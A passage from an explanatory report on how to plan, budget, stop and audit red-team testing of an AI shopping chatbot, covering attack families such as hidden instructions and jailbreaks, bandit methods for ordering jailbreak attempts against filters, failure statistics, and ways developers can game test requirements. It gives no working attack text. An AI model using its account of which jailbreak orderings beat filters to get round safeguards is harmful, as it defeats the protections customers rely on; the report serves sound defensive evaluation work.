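| False entries planted in stored records | 3% | $1,000,000 | $30,000 | 15 | 30 |

The products add up to $260,000, so each $1,000 gets one hour.

The computing budget needn't follow the same proportions. An attack program works best where software can recognize a success, such as a leaked card number, while testing by posing as a customer may need a person to judge whether the chatbot revealed too much. Testers also have to choose which model writes the attacks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) compared using many prompts from a cheap model with using fewer from an expensive one. Forecasts based on small samples picked the better option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the option that was better more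 often. The improvement is small, so a cautious team would split its budget between the two models until one was clearly ahead.

In the first 100 hours, the testers finish the known attacks and spend 10 hours on fresh attacks in each family. They could then carry on with the original plan, but some of the remaining hours have become much more valuable than others. A rough measure is

value of ten more hours = chance of finding a new weakness × (chance × loss)

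| Attack family | Result so far | Chance that ten more hours find something new | Value of those hours | Hours left in the plan | Revised hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat jailbreaks | Skilled testers got nowhere | 10% | $9,000 | 80 | 45 |
| Hidden instructions | Five attacks worked, all through one weakness | 5% now, 30% after a fix | $5,000 now, $30,000 after a fix | 90 | 70 |
| Posing as a customer | Chatbot revealed details of someone else's order, but no card number | 40% | $16,000 | 30 | 60 |
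| Planted records | Nothing, but the tester was new to this | 30% | $9,000 | 20 | 45 |
| Methods never tried | Not started | Unknown | Unknown | 80 | 80 |

The hidden instructions are the biggest proven problem, but a sixth attack through the same weakness would add little. The testers report the weakness to the developers and save most of those 70 hours for testing the repaired chatbot. They double the time originally left for posing as a customer, because a chatbot that reveals someone else's order may reveal more. They also give planted records more time and a different tester.

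The revised hours aren't strictly proportional to the values, because a value falls after every ten hours of testing that find nothing. The chances are also only the testers' guesses, so the testers should write down each guess and the reasons for it before continuing. An auditor can then see whether the evidence justified changing the hours or the team simply preferred one kind of work.

The 80 hours for new methods stay the same. Nobody has used them yet, so no results justify a cut or an increase. A team that moved hours only toward methods that had already worked would never try new ones.

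### Exploiting what works and exploring the rest

Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown odds. Each play can win money and reveals something about that machine's odds. If the gambler always plays the machine with the best record, they may never discover a better one, but continuing to try every machine wastes money on bad ones.

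*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) applies this idea to a library of 30 published jailbreak methods. For each harmful request, a program could try five of them. The simplest approach was to try them in order of past success. An alternative, Thompson sampling, also learns during the test. It starts from each method's record, counted as if it came from five attempts, and estimates

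success rate = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

A method with a 60 percent record starts with three successes in five attempts, for an estimate of 4/7, or 57 percent. If it then fails six times in a row, the estimate drops to 4/13, or 31 percent, about the same as for a method with a 20 percent record that the program hasn't tried yet (2/7, or 29 percent). Before each request, the program draws a random plausible success rate for every method and first tries the method with the highest rate. Methods with few attempts have a wide range of plausible rates, so they sometimes get the highest rate and another chance.

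Trying attack methods in order of past success worked on 77 percent of requests within five tries against GPT-5.2 without an added defense. With a filter called LlamaGuard in place, the same order worked on only 19 percent, because the method that had ranked first fell out of the top ten and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. Thompson sampling raised the success rate against the filtered model to 25 percent, and a program that combined feedback with a language model's judgment about which methods suited each request raised it to 35 percent.

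Part of the drop from 77 to 19 percent occurred because the filter made the system harder to break, but at least 16 points came from trying the methods in a bad order, based on an outdated ranking. A tester who had stuck to that ranking would have made the filter look considerably better than it was.

When the old ranking is still good, exploring makes the first attempt less likely to work. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first method tried worked on 92 percent of requests in the historical order, but on 86 percent with Thompson sampling. Learning during the test is therefore most useful after something has changed, such as the model or its filters.

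These programs choose among methods that somebody has already listed, so they can't discover new ones. They also count a trivial success as much as a disastrous one, and they keep rewarding a method that works, even though the shop's supplier wants to find different weaknesses. A team could deal with the last two problems by counting only new findings and weighting them by severity.

Human testers also get far fewer plays than a program does. *Red-Bandit* (2025) uses a bandit method to choose among styles of attack, and the method performs well only after enough queries to identify the best one. *Red-Bandit* suggests that the same method could choose among human red-teamers. If each play is a ten-hour block of testing, though, the supplier has only 30 left after the first 100 hours. That is enough to follow the principle but too few to let a formula make the decisions.

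*RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a simpler system, built for an Amazon competition. One mode chooses conversation branches at random to find unexpected behavior, and another follows the branch that has worked best so far. The system drops branches that rarely succeed but can add new ones in response to the target's behavior. The supplier's plan similarly reserves separate hours for exploration and allows testers to return to an attack family that looked unpromising.

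### How plans go wrong

After a widely reported incident, managers often want to know whether the same thing could happen to them. It's reasonable to check, since a publicized attack attracts imitators. But developers usually hurry to block that attack, so testers who spend weeks on it may find less than they would elsewhere. Signs of overreacting include test scenarios that closely resemble the latest headlines, and hours reassigned when nobody has changed an estimate of likelihood or severity. The bank rules help by requiring approval for changes to the plan. The supplier could also limit how many hours it reassigns in response to one incident, and take none of them from the time for new methods.

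Rare but severe harms can get too little testing because someone guessed their likelihood too low. In the supplier's plan, the testers gave planted records 30 hours because they put the chance of an attempt at 3 percent. At 10 percent, they would have given them 79 hours, and few teams can tell those two probabilities apart. If a plan takes its likelihoods from past incidents, a harm that hasn't happened yet gets a likelihood of zero and therefore no hours, however severe it is. A severe family that gets almost no time in several tests in a row is a sign of this problem. The simplest remedy is a minimum number of hours for every severe harm, whatever its estimated likelihood.

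Teams also give up on a family too early because the wrong person tried it. Assume that there is a 50 percent chance that the chatbot has a weakness to planted records. A strong tester would find it in ten hours 70 percent of the time, and a weak one 10 percent of the time. If the strong tester finds nothing, the chance that the weakness exists falls to

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23 percent

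If the weak tester finds nothing, it falls only to 47 percent, so the team has learned almost nothing. The two results look identical in a log that records only hours and successes, so the log should also show who worked on each family and whether that person has found similar weaknesses before. If only one person has tried a family, and that person also missed the auditor's planted flaw, someone else should test that family before the team moves the hours elsewhere.

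## Deciding how much testing is enough

The supplier's plan divides 400 hours among different attacks, but nothing in it shows that 400 is the right total. Testers can always try one more attack, so a standard needs a rule for when they may stop. The right rule depends on what a run of failed attacks can prove.

### What 300 failures prove

Suppose the testers send the chatbot 300 attack emails and none of them gets a card number. If each email had a chance p of working, independently of the others, all 300 would fail with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5 percent when

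p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

Because the testers saw no successes, they can be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below about 1 percent. At a higher rate, they would have seen at least one success more than 95 percent of the time.

A success rate of 1 percent would still give a fraudster who also sends 300 emails a 95 percent chance of getting a card number. To show that this chance is at most 10 percent, the testers would need to send about 8,500 emails without a single success, or 28 times as many as the fraudster.

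The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 emails are 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and all the rewordings of an idea work or fail together, the testers have only ten independent results. The upper bound is then 26 percent. A judge that misses a quarter of successes has a smaller effect, raising the bound from 1 percent to 1.3 percent.

The biggest limitation is that the bound covers only attacks from the same source as the sample. If one program wrote all the emails, the result applies only to emails that program would write, and a larger sample can't extend it to methods the program never uses. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian research institute AI4I, covers 7,826 harmful goals and reports that the best attack succeeded 6.1 percent of the time against Claude Fable 5. With a sample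 that large, the margin of error from chance is only about half a percentage point, but the figure holds only for the four families of automated attack the testers used. CAISI's red team used new attacks to raise the success rate against Claude from 11 to 81 percent, an increase that rerunning the old attacks would not have predicted.

### Repeated attempts and misleading averages

An attacker who can try k times, with an independent chance p each time, succeeds at least once with probability

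1 − (1 − p)^k

When CAISI attempted each of its five hijacking tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.

If every task had had a 57 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, all 25 attempts at a task would have failed less than once in a billion times (0.43²⁵), and the average would have been practically 100 percent. It was only 80 percent because the tasks differed, and repetition adds almost nothing to a task that already succeeds nearly every time. CAISI's average could have come from very different sets of tasks, as these two invented cases show.

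| | Success rates of the five tasks on one attempt | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 25 attempts | Average, 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 95%, 90%, 70%, 30%, 0% | 57% | 80% | 80% |
| Case B | 93%, 93%, 93%, 4%, 2% | 57% | 81% | Nearly 100% |

In case A, the agent never does the fifth task, however often the attacker asks, while in case B it eventually does all five. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the averages for 1 and 25 attempts alone, but the difference is crucial if the fifth task is the ransom attack. Putting an average rate into the formula also overstates the average result whenever the rates differ between tasks. Reporting results for each task avoids both problems, provided they cover as many attempts as the threat model allows.

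A real attacker could succeed more than 80 percent of the time by changing the attack after each failure. CAISI repeated the same attacks and relied on the model's replies varying from run to run.

Repeating an attack also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly reports a success in 1 percent of attempts, a chatbot that never fails will appear to fail at least once in 63 percent of tests with 100 attempts each (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says OpenAI expects its jailbreak test results to vary more when attackers have a large budget, because a good score then requires both the model and the grader to be robust in every scenario. Someone should check apparent successes by hand before they count against a developer.

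### How long experts take to break a model

A pass condition can instead set the minimum effort a working attack must take, measured in expert hours, money or queries to the model. Queries are the easiest to audit because the developer's logs record them, but a carefully chosen query counts the same as a random one. Money combines labor and computing in one figure, such as FAR.AI's estimate of more than $14,000 for the two strongest models it tested, but that figure changes with prices. Hours are easy to understand, but the number needed depends heavily on who does the work.

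The best-known figures for red-teaming effort in hours come from the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long. By the time of the report, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

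The two tests involved rather different work, because the expert found and applied a publicly known attack in the first but had to invent one in the second. If someone published the second attack, the next person could probably use it in minutes too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It also varies a lot with the target. On one model, the team needed about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harms. Among recent models from different companies, some took 30 minutes and others 5 hours. If a standard accepted one figure per model, a developer could report the time for its best-defended subject.

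The latest results, from 2026, are less precise. Penligent, a security company that summarized OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing up to the launch in July, some of them within hours. OpenAI had meanwhile used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. A pass condition should measure the effort an attacker would need, which OpenAI's figure does not show because it measures the defender's effort.

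UK AISI's testers also had extensive "grey-box" access in those rounds, meaning they knew or could see parts of the system that an ordinary user can't. In separate work on its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some safeguards so the team could test others in isolation. An outsider would probably take much longer, and UK AISI expects that a novice would have needed far more than 7 hours in the earlier test.

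That access is still sensible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving red teams extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than they can. The test report should state those advantages so that readers don't assume an outsider would need the same number of hours as the testers.

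OpenAI published a refusal rate of 91.5 percent on its own cyber jailbreak tests for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement on those tests, but it doesn't show how many hours a skilled person would need to find a jailbreak that works on most requests.

### Is seven hours a lot?

Whether seven hours would stop an attacker depends on how long the rest of the attacker's project takes. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) offer a way to work this out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

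In this method, experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-teamer then tries to get the model to fulfill them, which produces a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

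Clymer and colleagues then assume that safeguards delay an attacker without changing what the attacker does:

p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number the attacker would make per day on an unprotected model, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get around the safeguards. The two p's are the chances of causing the harm after a given time, with and without safeguards. With safeguards, the same work gives the same chance of success but takes E(r) longer.

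Suppose ten people a year attempt a project that takes 200 requests at ten a day, and anyone who finishes has a 5 percent chance of causing the harm. Half of them give up after 30 days and half after 100. With eight-hour days and invented figures throughout, the results are:

| What the safeguards require | Extra time | Total time | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 20 days | 0.5 |
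| 7 hours to find one universal jailbreak | About 1 day | 21 days | 0.5 |
| 2 hours for each request | 50 days | 70 days | 0.25 |
| 7 hours for each request | 175 days | 195 days | 0 |

The safeguards give almost no protection against someone who can find the universal jailbreak in 7 hours. OpenAI gives a similar reason for focusing on universal jailbreaks in cyber misuse, where serious harm takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attack on the shop, however, only has to work once, because a single reply can contain a card number.

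Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that such a case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. They also describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Nobody knows how many people would attempt a biological attack or when they would give up. The calculation is still useful because a developer has to write down guesses about both to run it, and an outsider can then check whether the conclusion holds under different guesses.

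The institute's guidance relies on the same kind of written argument. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, asks a developer to state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, and then to list the safeguards. The developer gathers evidence from red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks, uses third parties to collect or assess it, and plans regular reassessments. It then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and ideally lets outsiders criticize its reasoning. A later post, UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, adds that thresholds on measured effectiveness would make release decisions more transparent. Neither post sets a universal number of testing hours, which is reasonable because the amount needed depends heavily on the harm.

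### How the Common Criteria rate an attack

Certifiers of security products have had to quantify effort for much longer. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards and firewalls. Version 3.1 of the accompanying evaluation method scores each attack on five factors and adds up the scores.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 4 for up to a month, rising to 19 for more than six months |
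| Expertise | 0 for a layperson, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Opportunity | 0 if access is unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialized, 7 if custom-made, 9 if several kinds are custom-made |

A product resists attackers with "basic" potential if every working attack needs at least 10 points. The thresholds are 14 for "enhanced-basic", 20 for "moderate" and 25 for "high". Evaluators look for attacks up to the claimed level of resistance. If they find one above that level, they record it as a residual vulnerability and the product can still pass. The scheme therefore doesn't require proof that a product is unbreakable.

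Suppose an expert finds a jailbreak in 7 hours with public information, an ordinary computer and unlimited access. The attack gets 6 points, all for expertise, and the model does not reach even the basic level. If the expert had needed sensitive inside information, the total would be 13, enough for basic but not for enhanced-basic. So a developer could gain more points by keeping its design secret than by making the attack take three weeks.

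The table would need changes for use with AI. It gives 0 points for time to both a 10-minute attack and a 7-hour one, so UK AISI's fortyfold difference would not change the score unless the expertise required also changed. It also doesn't count account bans directly. The smart card rules score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of using it, which is worth copying because a novice may need only a minute to paste a jailbreak that took an expert a month to invent.

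GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes a similar approach, combining several kinds of evidence into "safeguard levels" that show whether a deployment can withstand different attackers. It also recommends judging each major version of a service separately, because companies may offer the same model with different safeguards.

### Stopping when the budget runs out

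The simplest stopping rule is a fixed time budget that matches the assumed attacker's effort. The shop's clause sets 40 hours because its drafter assumed that a fraudster would give up after that. Everyone knows in advance how long testing will take, and the developer can't stop early because the first day went well.

The rule assumes that an hour of testing finds at least as much as an hour of attacking. Weak testers may need 40 hours to find what a good fraudster would find in five. The rule also assumes a single attacker. If each fraudster who spends 40 hours has a 3 percent chance of finding a working attack, and a hundred fraudsters try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95 percent. Anyone who succeeds can then sell the attack to the others. The amount of testing for a popular service should reflect the combined effort of its attackers, which is much harder to estimate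 than how long one person will keep trying.

A fixed budget of testing hours becomes outdated as attack tools improve, even if attackers spend no more time. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A standard should therefore specify the attacker's tools as well as the hours, and require testers to use tools at least as good.

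### Stopping when new findings dry up

Testers can also stop once they rarely find anything new. Suppose the supplier's testers find four distinct weaknesses in their first 100 hours, two in the next 100, and one in each of the two 100-hour blocks after that. The supplier might then reasonably spend its money on fixing those eight weaknesses instead of on more testing.

When testers stop finding new weaknesses and the discovery curve flattens, they may have run out of ideas. A weak team can reach that point on its first day, and its curve will look like that of a strong team that has found nearly everything. Before stopping, the supplier could bring in someone with a different specialty for 20 hours. If that person quickly finds three more weaknesses, the flat curve reflected the first team's limits more than the chatbot's security. A new attack tool can also restart discoveries.

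Good–Turing estimation puts a number on what remains. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it from their codebreaking work in the Second World War, and ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many species they haven't seen. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly

number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations

Suppose testers recorded 50 successful attacks, which exploited eight weaknesses 20, 12, 8, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Three weaknesses appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next successful attack will reveal a new weakness is 3/50, or 6 percent. A standard could let testers stop when this estimate falls below, say, 2 percent.

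This estimates how often new weaknesses will turn up, not how many there are. A related formula from the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for the number still unseen by dividing the square of the number seen once by twice the number seen twice. Here that is 3² / (2 × 1), or 4.5. If one of the three weaknesses seen once had appeared a second time, the result would be 2² / (2 × 2), or 1. With so few observations, the difference is not a sound basis for a release decision.

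Both formulas assume that testers keep sampling attacks in the same way and that nobody changes the chatbot in the meantime. A program that reworded the most successful attack 450 more times would bring the total to 500 successes and the Good–Turing estimate down to 0.6 percent, even though nobody had looked for a new weakness. Weak testers who repeat the few tricks they know produce a similar result. If attackers get a new tool, they start drawing from a different set of attacks, and the old estimate no longer applies. The method is also useless for a system that has never failed, because there are no successful attacks to count.

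Auditors can plant flaws to estimate how many weaknesses the testers missed, even when the testers are weak. Suppose an auditor hides ten flaws, and the testers find five of them along with eight real weaknesses. If the real weaknesses are as hard to find as the planted ones, the testers found about half of each, so about eight real weaknesses remain undiscovered. Auditors will probably plant flaws that are too easy to find, which would make the estimate too low, but the estimate is at least based on the testers' demonstrated skill.

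### Stopping when a measurement is precise enough

When testing only has to measure how often a known attack works, testers can stop once the estimate is precise. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable. Pilditch, who designed the method, reports in *Knowing When to Stop* that it removed 57 to 97 percent of the planned trials in nine validation settings without changing the overall conclusions. The method is more cautious where successes are rare and important.

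Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, also favor sequential tests, which check the results as they come in, over fixed-size benchmarks. In either approach, the tester has to choose the stopping criterion beforehand, because a developer who can stop whenever the score looks good will eventually get a good score by luck.

These methods could save the supplier a lot of money on its fixed suite and regression tests, which it could spend on new attacks. They don't show when to stop looking for new attacks, because even a very precise estimate can omit the method that a fraudster will use next month.

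### Testing after release

Any decision to stop testing is provisional, because many more people can attack a model after release and share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing for as long as the model is in use. Their red team searches social media for new jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets. If the estimated risk is about to cross the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

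They checked the one-month limit by simulating a universal jailbreak that appears suddenly. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because each attacker still had a long project to complete. The shop's supplier would have to react much faster, since a fraudster can have card numbers within hours of buying a working attack.

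## Judging whether a red-teaming requirement has been met

The shop sees little of its supplier's testing beyond a report, perhaps a single page, and has to decide from that whether to trust the chatbot with card numbers. Auditors and regulators are in much the same position. As CSET (2025) points out, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that there are none. Anyone who receives a report that lists no weaknesses therefore has to judge how well the testers searched.

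### The evidence to ask for

The AI Research Center (TAIRC) argues in *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* that a tester can break a model in minutes and still leave it unclear what the failure proves. A screenshot of a bad reply may leave out the earlier messages, the model version or the number of retries, so a buyer should ask for these details.

| Evidence | What it guards against | How to check it |
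|---|---|---|
| Exact version, instructions, tools and active safeguards | A test of a stricter system than the one on sale | Compare the tested configuration with the live one |
| Threat model, dated before testing | An attacker chosen to fit the results | List every way into the product and look for any that nobody attacked |
| Testers' skill and access | Testers who couldn't have found much | Ask what they found elsewhere, and whether they found a planted flaw |
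| Hours, money and attempts | A short search presented as a long one | Compare the stated hours with the times in the log |
| Log of all attacks, including failures | Omitted successes, or one trick counted many times | Group the attacks by idea and look for gaps in the log |
| Scoring rules, dated before testing | A lenient judge, or rules changed to suit the results | Reread a random sample of replies marked safe |
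| Fixes and retests | A block on one wording presented as a repair | Run reworded attacks on the live version |

Rereading replies takes little work and catches many of the judge's errors. Suppose 3 percent of the replies that the judge marked safe contain a disclosure. An auditor who rereads a random 100 of them has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one disclosure (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). If the auditor rereads only five, the minimum sample that the EU's Code requires for each evaluation, the chance is 14 percent.

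Some of this evidence is dangerous to circulate, since attackers can reuse the jailbreaks recorded in a log. TAIRC suggests putting the dangerous details in a restricted annex and publishing the methods and limitations. A small company will usually need an auditor to read the annex on its behalf.

### How developers game each kind of requirement

Developers can game a fixed suite by training on it. When they do, the listed attacks fail but reworded copies or new attacks succeed. Chinese agencies already prepare chatbots for the national test. One of Alibaba's filters did much worse on new prompts than on public ones, possibly because the public ones had leaked into its training data. An auditor could reword 50 of the listed attacks, then run the originals and the reworded copies several times each. The auditor could also ask how the developer kept test prompts out of its training data. The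 EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* mentions canary strings, unique markers that a test's owner puts in the test files so that developers can recognize those files and exclude them.

A goal-based requirement is harder to train for than a fixed attack suite, but a developer can more easily appear to meet it by using weak testers, whose failure to find anything looks like success, as when Gemini 3.6 Flash found nothing wrong with Gemini 4 Argon. Weak testers tend to miss planted flaws, and their logs often show them sending stock prompts and moving on after each refusal.

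A developer can also choose a narrow threat model. CSET compares this to a red team that tests a bank's locks because it brought lockpicks, when the bank's main concern may be employees who can be manipulated. If the shop's chatbot reads email and the log contains no attack by email, the test missed an obvious attack route. In 2026, OpenAI published prompt-injection results for only one kind of agent use, so a buyer planning a different use had no figure for it.

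Choosing a favorable scoring method is the hardest trick to spot from a summary of the results. A keyword check and a stricter judge can give very different success rates for the same jailbreaks, so a developer could report whichever rate is lower.

Even a sensible scoring rule can mislead readers who don't know about it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, notes that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. This is the cautious choice in a capability test because it assumes the model could have helped, but in a test of safeguards the same refusal counts in the developer's favor. OpenAI disclosed its rule, so readers can allow for it. Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such choices, so that it can compare their decisions without dictating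 them.

These examples show how much the choices matter, but they aren't evidence that any of these companies meant to deceive, since an honest developer can also hire weak testers or trust a poor judge.

### Warning signs in a tester's offer

Many companies buy their red-teaming from a vendor. In February 2026, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, released *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* to help buyers recognize superficial "jailbreak-only" offers. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* lists the main warning signs:

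- The vendor presents a stock library of jailbreaks as its own work.
- It promises one-click testing or complete coverage.
- It looks only at what a model writes, even when the model can also act through tools.
- It gives a score without explaining how it rates severity or how anyone could reproduce the result.

A buyer can check whether a vendor is reusing public prompts by searching public suites for a sample of the vendor's prompts. Stock prompts are fine for regression tests, but a vendor that charges for original attacks should be able to show some. Promising complete coverage is worse than reusing stock prompts, because nobody can know every attack.

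Under OWASP's criteria, good vendors find problems that are new to the buyer's system, test over several messages and have people verify the most serious findings. The German security testing firm usd (2026) thinks the guide is solid but gives automated tools too much prominence. It also objects to OWASP's division of systems into simple and advanced, since even a simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. The firm sells testing by human experts, so it has an interest in criticizing automated tools, but its objection to the division is clearly right about the shop's chatbot.

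OWASP followed this in October with its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which divides an exercise into eight phases, from planning to remediation, and emphasizes reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, reports that the July draft's measures include attack success rate, false positives and pass@k, which usually means the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Under the draft, testers also add each confirmed attack to the developer's regression tests and supply a way to detect it.

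A finding can be reproducible even if the model's replies vary, so an auditor who tries an attack only once may wrongly dismiss the finding. A useful entry would include a result such as "6 successes in 20 attempts on version 4.2, with the reply filter on", the full conversation and the scoring rule.

### How NIST briefed its red-teamers

NIST's pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program shows how to give testers a goal without a list of attacks. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organizations submitted seven applications. According to TAIRC, 51 red-teamers took part between December 2024 and January 2025, and NIST gave them definitions and examples of prohibited information.

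NIST (2025) instructed testers to reveal vulnerabilities and make the applications' guardrails fail in three scenarios. One application had to discuss a television series without spoilers; the spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information. Another had to plan meals around a user's diet. The third gave travel advice, and NIST's example of a failure was giving driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. NIST left the choice of attacks to the testers.

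An application could violate its guardrail by releasing prohibited information or withholding permitted information, so a chatbot that refused to discuss television at all would also have failed.

Afterwards, the testers filled in a questionnaire about how many attacks they tried, how many worked, how much effort it took, whether they had to adapt their strategy, and whether they came across harms outside the scenario. A developer could do the same with very little effort, and it would help an auditor see whether the testing was adaptive. The auditor should still check the answers against the log, because testers may misjudge their own success.

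Even these simple scenarios were hard to score. NIST's annotators reviewed 508 conversations from the whole pilot and judged whether the application had broken its guardrail. Their uncalibrated answers were yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. Because annotators couldn't decide in 15 percent of judgments about topics such as recipes and plot twists, a report on weapons advice should explain how it handled doubtful replies.

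The pilot also compared red-teaming to short lists of fixed prompts and to ordinary use. NIST published three examples, scored for risk from 0 (lowest) to 10 (highest).

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each type of test gave the worst result for a different application, so none could have replaced the other two. Because the overall score matches the worst of the three each time, a good result on one test couldn't offset a bad one on another. The scores are rough, since they combine several judgments, including how useful the answers were, and since the lists had only three to eight prompts.

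Testers of a live product need limits as well as a goal. TAIRC recommends agreeing beforehand which systems are off limits, who can stop the exercise and whether testers may continue after confirming a severe finding. The shop's testers might be allowed to email the chatbot but not real customers, and be required to stop if they reach a genuine card number.

### Who should test

A developer's own staff know the system and can start immediately, but they may hope to find nothing. Outsiders have less reason to protect the product, and their backgrounds affect what they look for. *Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare chatbot, for which academics, patient advocates and a competitor's engineers would probably explore different problems.

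Appendix 3.5 of the EU's Code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate the model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own evaluations. These outside evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer and free to reach their own conclusions. They need expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and good information security. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. It may not store or analyze their test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder for the developer to train on their attacks.

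The Code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already accepted. The second is when the developer looked early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could abuse this exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, so the AI Office should ask to see the call and the replies.

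Public evidence of compliance is patchy. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared eight developers' practices with the Code:

| Developer and model | Outside testing | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organizations | At most three weeks of continuous access |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Company could review and redact what they published |
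| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed organizations, with up to five weeks' access | Google's own experts rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed organizations, with more than five weeks' access | Company could review and redact what they published |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Tests covered "general safety issues" |

The institute listed no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. OpenAI's three weeks is less than the 20 business days that the Code suggests, but this doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days cover more than access to the model.

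Developers' record on outside evaluation in 2026 is mixed. In January, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reported that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, and that the Code doesn't specify what suitable access means in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published the same month, listed Meta and Chinese companies among those that hadn't signed the Code. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers. Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access beforehand, according to Martino Lena. A few days afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Withholding a model from one institute doesn't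 necessarily breach the Code, because other evaluators can do the job, but it shows how much still depends on the developer's choice.

That choice also puts pressure on the evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that they may avoid unwelcome findings because they need the developer's cooperation to test its next model. A buyer should therefore ask who chose the evaluators, who paid them and who could veto publication. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*.

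The AI Office has started to define who qualifies as an independent evaluator. In July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organizations with a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says the office's views may still change. A score would make it harder for a developer to present a friendly consultant as an independent expert, though strict criteria could shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

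### Two reports compared

Suppose two suppliers each send the shop a one-page report.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
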